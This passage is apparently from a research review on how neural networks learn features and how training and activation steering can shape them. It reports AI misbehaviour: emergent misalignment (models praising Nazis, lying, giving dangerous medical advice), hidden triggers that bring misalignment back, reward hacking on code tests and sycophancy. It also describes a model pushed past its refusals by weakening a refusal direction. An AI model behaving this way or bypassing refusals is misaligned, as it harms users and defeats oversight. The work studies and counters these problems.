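A relevant input should push the output in the same direction in both networks, which gives a large positive score. For an irrelevant input, the direction is random, so the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of inputs that score below −u therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs score above u. If 50 inputs score above u and 4 score below −u, about 4 of the 50, or 8%, are probably false discoveries. The procedure finds the lowest u that keeps this estimated share of false discoveries within a chosen limit, such as 10%, and selects the inputs that score above it.

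The proof follows SGD step by step and relies on a symmetry among irrelevant directions. If rotating the irrelevant part of the input space changes neither the distribution of the data nor that of the initial weights, then rotating the data rotates each SGD update to the first layer, so every step preserves the symmetry. The distribution of the slopes for irrelevant inputs is therefore the same in every direction, and when there are many inputs, each slope is approximately normal with a mean of zero. This holds at any step chosen in advance, even if training hasn't converged.

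The assumptions are demanding. The network's first layer must be fully connected, the two halves of the data must be independent, and the learning rates and batches must not depend on the data. The relevant inputs must be a substantial share of all inputs, and their slopes must be large and mostly have the same sign. Rotational symmetry is the most restrictive condition, because it rules out discrete inputs and many kinds of correlation. The proof doesn't cover Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so rotating the data doesn't simply rotate the update.

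Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits false discoveries but doesn't ensure any true ones. In one simulation, 250 of 500 inputs were relevant and the limit on the false discovery rate was 10%. With 2,000 examples, a fully connected network found 83% of the relevant inputs, and 7.5% of its selections were false. It found 19% with 1,000 examples and 3% with 500, although the average rate of false discoveries stayed below 10%. The method can also miss an input whose positive and negative slopes cancel, which the AGOP avoids by squaring the slopes before averaging.

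The method has a more basic limitation as an explanation of a network, because its guarantee is about the data. Sawaya counts an input as irrelevant if it adds no information about the label once the other inputs are known. In the cow and camel photographs, either cue reveals the label, so both would count as irrelevant, although the trained model uses both. The method's assumptions exclude such data, but a shortcut is a problem because it carries some of the same information about the label as the core feature.

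### Tracing behaviour to training text

For language models, researchers have looked for explanations in the training text instead. An influence function estimates how the loss on a query z′ would change if a training example z counted for slightly less:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the two gradients point the same way after the correction for curvature, training on z also helps with z′. The approximation is very accurate in simple cases. Suppose a model has one weight, and minimizing squared error sets it to the average of 100 numbers. Removing a number that is 10 above the average lowers the average by 10/99, or about 0.101, and the influence calculation gives 10/100, or 0.1.

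Large networks are a harder case because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to chance variation between training runs. Influence scores therefore need to be tested by retraining the network.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on five transformers, each with about 67 million weights, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They covered 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, such as the rule that allows "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" but not "Most adults who left Victoria noticed herself". For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the correct versions. They set aside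 the sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, and retrained the model.

In all 15 cases and all five models, removing the evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The effect was fairly specific, since removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3.

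The influential sentences were often ones that a person would not have picked. Many shared part of the relevant grammatical structure with the test sentences, while shared words mattered much less. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less harm than removing the indirect evidence, so someone who looked only for direct examples would miss much of what these models learned from.

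Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find text that is known to matter. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular construction or fact, and kept the queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For each query, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of these sentences contained the target when it was a construction like "There are few cars", using the best of three versions of the method. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure for that model was at most 30%, whereas a simple search for matching words found them every time. Influence functions did considerably better on reflexives in models trained on less text.

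Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, such as Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, so they could not measure how much these figures vary by chance.

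An influence score also doesn't show which property of an example mattered. A photograph of a cow on grass could have a high score because of the cow or the grass. Finding out which would require training on photographs in which cows and grass appear separately.

### From training text to internal parts

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to single attention heads. They concentrated on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable. They restricted the influence formula to the head's own weights and replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how well the head continues such patterns.

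The training samples that most influenced the formation of induction heads were highly repetitive: LaTeX, XML and even meaningless strings of repeated letters. In Pythia language models with 14 million to 160 million weights, blocking the gradients from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which supports the view that induction heads contribute to this ability.

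But the heads eventually reached about the same strength in every case. They also continued to develop when the researchers blocked 95% of the samples in part of the run. The influential samples therefore explain when the heads formed, but not why the finished models have them. The better explanation is that repetition is so common in text that almost any large sample contains enough for the heads to form.

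Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, connect data and structure without retraining. They define a susceptibility, which is the response of one part of a network to a small change in the data, such as a little more legal text or computer code. They show that it is possible to estimate this response from the trained network, by making small random changes to the weights that mostly keep the training loss low. For an attention head and one token (a word or part of a word) in its context, the susceptibility is

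χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance over the random changes, φ is the change in overall loss due to the head's own weights, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. If χ is negative, the changes to the head that harm the model overall tend to harm this prediction in particular, so the head probably helps to make it. If χ is positive, the head probably works against it.

In a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, these values separated the induction heads from the other heads. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, repeated the measurement at four points in training and saw the induction heads' specialisation emerge. They also found a previously unnoticed structure that deals with spaces and line breaks.

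Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model's heads responded in similar ways. One cluster contained exponents in mathematical expressions, and another contained words like "thus" and "therefore". They propose that tokens cluster together when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has become sensitive to those reasons. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are probably not peculiar to one small model.

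These results show only that patterns in text correlate with patterns of response, because the researchers did not remove the text and retrain the network. A susceptibility depends on the data and the current weights, not on how training reached those weights. It therefore gives information about the history of training only when researchers repeat the measurement during training, as Wang and colleagues did.

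### Learned early, or still in use?

A feature learned early may play no part in the finished network. The network might have needed it only to learn something else. Chen and colleagues raise a similar possibility in the BERT study, comparing such structures to the human tailbone. They add that removing a structure from a finished network doesn't show whether it is still useful, because the rest of the network may have adapted to its presence. The network could then fail without the structure even if it no longer does anything useful.

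The best reply is to combine the two kinds of experiment. Blocking a structure during training tests whether the network needs it to learn something, and disabling it afterwards tests whether the network still depends on it. There is some evidence of both kinds for syntactic attention, since earlier researchers had found that removing the specialised heads from a trained model does more damage than removing others. However, in some of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations the network learned the shortcut first but ended up classifying both groups correctly, so knowing which feature it learned first would have been misleading about its final performance.

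### Different runs, different features

The random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, depend on a number called the seed. If another seed would have led to different features, the data and the learning rule can't fully explain the ones a network has. The explanation must also include the initial weights, as it does for the networks of Tsikouras and colleagues, where how much each neuron contributes depends on its initial weights. Someone who has recorded these weights can still explain the result, but the explanation is less useful for predicting what the next run will learn.

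In the language models that researchers have compared, the broad outline varies less between runs than this might suggest. Wang and colleagues trained four models with different initial weights and data orders, and the same kinds of token mostly ended up in the same parts of their map. In the BERT study, syntactic attention appeared in the same brief period in all three runs, although it was more stable afterwards in some than in others. Both studies compared only a few runs and looked at patterns that are common in text, so they don't show whether two models would behave the same way in rarer cases, such as when a shortcut conflicts with the core feature.

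Some of the apparent variation may come from the tools. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that a popular type of sparse autoencoder learns different features when it starts from different random weights, according to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026). Two people could therefore find different features in the same language model.

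Chen, Sheen and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a training method that controls how often each unit of the autoencoder is active, so that some units suit common features and others rare ones. On language models with up to 2 billion weights, it gave much more consistent results across seeds. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are the ones the language model uses, because a method can produce the same wrong features every time. This uncertainty also affects the susceptibility clusters. Gordon and colleagues found that about half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, and it isn't clear which method is wrong about the other half.

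### From inputs to computation

Knowing which inputs a network uses reveals little about what it does with them. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ depend on the same inputs but behave very differently. Beneventano and colleagues found that training with small batches produced a first layer that showed the relevant region of an MNIST image more clearly, but this doesn't explain what the network does with that region. A list of relevant inputs would be even less informative for a large language model, because almost any word can matter in some sentence and the list would include nearly everything.

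The work on influence functions and susceptibilities partly answers this objection, because some of it concerns internal parts as well as inputs. But an induction head is a simple mechanism that researchers understood before they traced its origins. Tracing the origins of a behaviour whose mechanism is unknown is much harder, because the method of Chen, Luo and Pan requires a measure of what the relevant part does.

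Cost is another obstacle. Chen, Luo and Pan also ran their method on OLMo-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and the samples the method ranked highest contained recognisable patterns. They could not afford to retrain a model of that size without those samples, so nobody knows whether removing them would have made a difference.

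## Can training be arranged so that a network learns the features we want?

In the BERT study, a penalty in the loss kept the network from learning one structure, and the network learned an alternative. Other researchers have tried to control what a network learns by changing the optimiser, the prompts or activations during training, the gradients, or the data. These methods act while the network is learning, whereas last-layer retraining reweights features the network already has.

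### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of SGD whose original purpose was to find flat solutions. In each step, it first moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, in the direction that raises the batch loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses that gradient for the downhill step:

w̃ = w + ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

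w ← w − η ∇L(w̃)

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that sharpness-aware minimization also helps a network learn features it would otherwise neglect. Suppose the output is v₁e + v₂h, where e and h are the network's internal responses to an easy and a hard feature, and v₁ and v₂ are last-layer weights. For one positive example, let e = 3, h = 0.5 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. The output is 3.5, so cross-entropy scales this example's gradient by only about 0.03.

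The uphill step lowers each last-layer weight in proportion to the response it multiplies, so it mostly weakens the easy feature. If ρ = 0.5 and the step changes only these two weights, the easy feature's weight becomes 0.51 and the hard feature's becomes 0.92. The output falls to 1.98 and the factor rises to 0.12. The push to improve the response becomes 3.8 times as large for the hard feature and 2.1 times as large for the easy one. This counteracts gradient starvation, because the network keeps learning from the example after the easy feature is enough to classify it.

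Springer and colleagues compared SGD with a simplified version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) on artificial data with two features. A straight line could separate the classes in one feature, while the classes formed two spirals in the other. Both methods classified the data perfectly, but only the SAM network learned the spirals well. SAM gives some examples more weight and also shifts each update towards the harder feature. Either effect alone helped the network learn the spirals, and the two together matched SAM.

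The gains on images were modest. On CelebA, a decoder's error on the harder feature fell from 20.9% with SGD to 15.1% with SAM. On digits above CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The differences on two other datasets, including Waterbirds, were within the variation between runs.

SAM also doesn't distinguish core features from shortcuts. In the Waterbirds experiment, the background was the harder feature to decode, so balancing the features better meant that the network learned more about the background. Someone still has to decide which feature the output should use.

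Batch size and learning rate give even less control. Large, noisy steps can suppress weak features, as the stochastic collapse calculation showed, but a shortcut is often the strongest feature in the data.

### A broad trait from narrow data

After their main training on text, language models usually go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected it, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reproduced the effect in models with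 as few as 500 million weights.

As with cows and camels, the data don't determine which feature the network learns. Every training example involves code, so "behave badly" and "behave badly when writing code" fit equally well. Suppose a linear model has one weight, w₀, that strengthens the trait everywhere and another, w₁, that strengthens it only for code. Any pair with w₀ + w₁ = 1 fits the data, and gradient descent from zero ends at 1/2 for each. The trait then appears at half strength in conversations without code, although the training data included none.

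Real models seem to lean further towards the broad trait. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found that the broad trait was a more efficient and more stable solution than the narrow one. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. They then tested 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. These tests used only one model and one dataset, which contained risky financial advice.

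*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in models without safety training, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

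### Supplying the trait during training

A model learns less about a trait from training data if something already makes it show that trait during training. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score of the correct next word has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Suppose the training text is in Spanish and the model gives the next word a probability of 0.01, so the gradient has size 0.99. If an instruction to write Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient shrinks to 0.05, about 20 times smaller. After training with the instruction, the model should still write English when the instruction is removed, because training has barely changed its default language.

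In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they placed "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out afterwards, the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalize instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

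The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets. This made the trained models far less misaligned, though they still learned the narrow task. One dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes in art, music and literature. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a strong inoculation prompt lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights.

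Another 2025 paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, gives a rough formula for the effect. The change in a trait, measured without the prompt, is

Δ = k(T_data − T_prompted)

where T_data is the strength of the trait in the training data and T_prompted is how strongly the original model shows it when given the prompt. The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over to conversations without the prompt.

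Suppose an unwanted trait, scored from 0 to 100, is at 90 in the training data and at 10 in the model by default. Ordinary training raises the model's default score to 90. If training instead uses a prompt that already brings out the trait at 80, and k = 1, the default score rises by only 10, to 20. A prompt that brings out the trait at 100 would lower the default score below 10.

The formula also predicts that the prompt will reduce how much the model learns wanted traits. If k = 0.8, a wanted trait that the prompt doesn't affect rises from 10 to 74 instead of 90. The trait rises even less if the prompt brings it out too. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. With a prompt for brevity, the model learned most of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt for playfulness also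 kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

They also used the method against a shortcut. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. On test data with the opposite pattern, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. This worked because the shortcut only narrows the range of scores, so the model still has to read the review to choose between 3 and 4. In the cow and camel data, a supplied background detector would predict every label, so no error would remain for the network to learn the animal from.

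### Steering instead of prompting

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the activations. It uses a persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. Researchers can extract one automatically from a verbal description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They add the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. (The more common use of such steering vectors is to change a model after training.)

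Suppose fitting the data requires a strength of 8 along this direction and the model starts at 1, so ordinary fine-tuning has to add 7. If steering supplies 5 during training, fine-tuning needs to add only 2, and the model ends at 3 once the steering stops. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors and this use of them in 2025.

### Is the gradient explanation right?

If the explanation is right, prompts that bring out more of the trait before training should prevent more of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues' data mostly support this, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four of their five cases. In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1, falling a little for large effects.

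The fifth case is harder to explain. It used a version of Qwen 2 fine-tuned on code that passed a visible test by returning a fixed answer, a form of reward hacking. None of the inoculation prompts made the original model do this, so the formula predicts no benefit. Yet every inoculation prompt reduced the reward hacking, while unrelated instructions did much worse. The original model had not learned to follow instructions, but it may have learned to early in fine-tuning, and the prompt may have taken effect then.

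A rival explanation is that the model ties part of the trait to the prompt, even if the prompt is irrelevant. Suppose every training example carries the same prompt, which does not itself produce the trait. In the linear model of insecure code, this adds a third weight that is active on every example, and gradient descent ends with each weight at 1/3. Without the prompt or any code, the trait then has a strength of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

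Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found this effect in fine-tuned language models and call it conditionalization. Wanted traits can become conditional in the same way. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's apparent success comes from conditionalization. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often made inoculation much worse at suppressing unwanted ones.

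Inoculation probably does more than tie the trait to the prompt. In the study of the 6.9-billion-weight models, inoculation prompts reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If training had simply tied the full trait to the prompt, the trait should have returned in full whenever the prompt was present.

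### Misalignment that returns

Conditional traits are dangerous because ordinary tests can miss them. In the linear model, for example, mixing harmless conversations into the insecure code data as a remedy pushes w₀ to 0 and w₁ to 1. The model then behaves well in ordinary conversation but shows the full trait when code is involved.

Dubiński and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, at most 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned after fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after fine-tuning on one with 90%. Fine-tuning a model on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

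Inoculated models have the same weakness, since the inoculation prompt can bring the misalignment back, as can harmless prompts of a similar form or even prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could trigger misalignment in models they had inoculated. The problem was smaller but still present when Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

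The method has other drawbacks. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used a version of the same maths task designed to rule out shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

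### Supplying the trait with extra weights

A prompt consists of words that later prompts may resemble. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoid this by supplying the trait with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. They proceed in three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the model, freeze its weights, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits.
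3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

An inoculation adapter doesn't require a prompt that can bring out the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers encoded with a cipher that the model could not use when asked, and they wanted it to learn French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during training.

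The adapters also give better evidence for the gradient explanation. Attaching one lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if it supplied part of what the network would otherwise learn from the data. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both wanted and unwanted traits, which may be conditionalization, but it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the matching adapter.

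In three experiments where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the researchers found none with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no triggers that the original model did not already have.

Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but its main drawback was that it retained less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues added gates that let training weaken the frozen adapter where it interfered. The gated versions retained more of the wanted traits, but some of the hidden triggers returned. The averages over the nine experiments are too uncertain to show how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

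Preventative steering did about as well as inoculation prompting overall, and it succeeded in two of the three experiments where no prompt could reliably bring out the unwanted trait. The worst method overall was a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on neutral text close to the original model's. It discourages all broad changes, including wanted ones.

### Taking a concept away

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. Researchers first find the directions in the model's activations that represent the concept. If there is one such direction, v, of length one, they replace every activation vector h with

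h − (v·h)v

which deletes the part of h that lies along v. For example, if v = (1, 0), then h = (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They do this throughout fine-tuning, for the gradients as well as the activations, and stop afterwards. During training the model can't use the concept to reduce its loss, so the data shouldn't teach it to rely on the concept.

This approach suits the cow and camel problem better than inoculation does. If we remove the background cue during training, the linear model has to learn the animal and reaches w₁ = 1, while the background weight gets no gradient and stays at zero. The model then correctly outputs 1 for a cow on sand, whereas after ordinary training it outputs −0.6.

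In a large network, the chosen directions may not capture the whole concept, and training can still use the part they miss. In Riché and colleagues' nine experiments, concept ablation on average gave a worse balance between wanted and unwanted traits than their adapters. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting when no prompt could bring out the unwanted trait. But most of these experiments concerned traits such as speaking French or using capitals, so they don't test how well concept ablation handles two features that predict the same label.

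### Choosing where the network learns something

Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), controls which weights learn from which data. For each kind of training example, the developer chooses a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients as they pass backwards through the network. A 1 lets a gradient through and a 0 blocks it. If an example's gradient for two weights is (0.4, −0.3) and the mask is (1, 0), the example changes only the first weight.

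A developer could use gradient masks to confine knowledge of dangerous biology to a chosen part of a network, then delete that part before releasing the model. The method works with any gradient-based optimiser, including Adam, because the masks act before the optimiser computes its step.

The obvious difficulty is that someone has to label the data. Unlabelled text on the same subject updates all the weights, so the rest of the network could learn what the masks were supposed to confine. The gradient explanation of inoculation suggests this might not happen, because once the chosen part can predict such text, little error remains to train the other weights. Tan and colleagues note a possible link between inoculation and this "absorption" of traits into particular parts of a network.

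### Choosing the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the structure they want in a network and work out which data should produce it. They do this by using the susceptibilities of Baker and colleagues in reverse. If dh is a small change in the mix of training data and dμ is the resulting change in the measurements of internal structure, then

dμ = χ dh

where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. To get a chosen dμ, they solve for the smallest dh that produces it. Suppose there is one measurement, and its susceptibilities to two kinds of text are 3 and 1. The smallest change that raises the measurement by 1 is to increase the weights of the two kinds by 0.3 and 0.1, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

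They first used this to control induction heads in new copies of the small transformer that Baker and colleagues had studied. The calculation singled out words and word fragments that continue repeated patterns. When they removed these from the loss, the heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave these two or four times the usual weight in the loss, the heads formed sooner and more strongly. Models trained on the original data usually had one induction head, while those trained with fourfold weighting often had three.

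The second experiment is closer to the choice between a core feature and a shortcut. Small transformers had to decide whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The string (()) is, but ))(( is not, although it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training data contained no strings like ))((, so a network could classify all of it correctly by either checking the nesting or just counting. Wang and Murfet used the missing strings to find out which rule each network had learned.

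The 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on the missing strings, and most of them learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. All 100 retrained networks learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses instead raised accuracy from 31% to 49.7%. The additions changed which rule the networks learned, even though counting and nesting give the same answer on every added string.

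The second set worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had intended. They had designed it to make the counting solution more complex, by a measure of how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Instead, both solutions became less complex, the nesting solution more so. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory of very small changes. To measure how the two solutions responded to the data, they also needed networks that had already learned each rule. Such networks would be hard to obtain for an unwanted trait that nobody has seen yet.

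### Theory and trial

Few of these methods came from a theory of which features SGD selects. The clearest exception is the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues used to counter gradient starvation. SAM was designed to find flat solutions, and the explanation in terms of features came later. Preventative steering and concept ablation came from work on finding meaningful directions in activations.

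Inoculation prompting seems to work because the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad behaviour. A member of the project gave this explanation in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, and inoculation adapters build on it. The original idea was that if the instructions ask for the behaviour that training rewards, a model can learn that behaviour without learning to disobey. The same person wrote that the method probably doesn't work this way.

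Patterning came from singular learning theory, which describes the solutions Bayesian inference favours, not the steps SGD takes. Among solutions that fit equally well, Bayesian inference favours those that constrain the weights least. Wang and Murfet have to assume that SGD tends to find the same solutions, which they call a hypothesis. In support, they cite Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling.

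## Can a trained network be steered through the features it has learned?

Researchers mostly steer models after training, not during fine-tuning. They look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks a concept, such as anger, and add it to or subtract it from the activations while the model writes an answer. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the steering stops.

If h is the vector of activations at one layer and d is a direction of length one, steering replaces h with

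h + εd

where ε sets the strength. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 2, the new activations are (4.2, 5.6), and the part of h that lies along d grows from 5 to 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the hard part is finding d.

### From labelled prompts to a direction

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, find the direction with a recursive feature machine, the kernel method that repeatedly reweights its inputs by the AGOP. Its inputs here are a language model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

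1. Write some prompts that involve the concept, labelled 1, and some that don't, labelled 0.
2. Run the language model on each prompt and record every layer's activations at the last token.
3. For each layer, train a recursive feature machine to predict the label from the activations.
4. Take the main direction of its AGOP, along which the predicted label changes most steeply on average.

The method gives one direction per layer, which is added at that layer for every token. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough to find these directions. Directions for different concepts can also be added together, and one such combination produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

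Simpler methods use the same activations to find a direction for the concept. One subtracts the average activation for prompts without the concept from the average for prompts with it. Another fits a linear or logistic regression and uses its weights as the direction. A third pairs prompts with and without the concept and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction of the differences in their activations.

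Beaglehole and colleagues compared these methods on the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. When they steered the models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, GPT-4o gave the recursive feature machine the best ratings, while PCA produced no valid programs. They checked 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. All the methods worked about equally well for translation between human languages.

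A direction can also capture degree. A recursive feature machine was trained on product reviews rated from 1 to 5, and the models were then asked to review 100 ordinary items. Changing ε moved their ratings gradually from very negative to very positive.

### Detecting hallucinations and toxic text

Beaglehole and colleagues also use the same directions for monitoring. They measure how far a text's activations lie along these directions at each layer, and train a final predictor on the measurements. The table compares their best detector that used a recursive feature machine with the best one that didn't. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B.

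| Benchmark | Target | With recursive feature machine | Without | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | hallucinations | 93.8 | 93.5 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | hallucinations | 68.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| AgentHarm | harmful content | 85.0 | 82.5 | 12.7 |
| ToxicChat | toxic content | 75.1 | 75.4 | 54.4 |
| TruthGen | untruthful content | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 |

Detectors that read the activations often did far better than GPT-4o, but little of that gain came from the recursive feature machine. Ordinary regression on the same activations did nearly as well, and slightly better on ToxicChat. The detectors also had an advantage over GPT-4o because they had been trained on labelled examples from the benchmarks.

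### Steering 512 concepts

The journal version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. It covers 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). Finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training samples (UC San Diego, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*). The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, and newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude. They also got a model to explain how to use cocaine by weakening the concept of refusal.

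The details of the method heavily affect how many of the 512 concepts a model can be steered towards. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and got an average score of 49.3% with the *Science* paper's settings.

They traced part of the problem to the choice of token. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the model's answer, and the *Science* paper always took activations from the second-to-last one. For fears, this gave a score of 10.3%, while a token two places earlier gave 74.5%. For moods, the second-to-last token was better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5%.

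Davarmanesh and colleagues begin their prompts for a concept with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". At each layer, they select whichever of the final tokens attends most to that instruction. They also replace the label 1 with the amount of attention from that token to the instruction. These "soft" labels account for the fact that an instruction to act afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?"

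| Method of finding the direction | Second-to-last token | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Difference of averages | 42.1 | 74.4 | not applicable |
| PCA | 40.9 | 73.8 | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

The recursive feature machine scored highest in every column, but the choice of token affected the score more than the choice of method. A plain difference of averages with a well-chosen token scored 74.4%, far above the recursive feature machine with the original token. Soft labels were less reliable on larger models. They raised the score from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama-3.1-70B. On the latter model, they helped only after the researchers tripled the number of prompts,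 and then only slightly.

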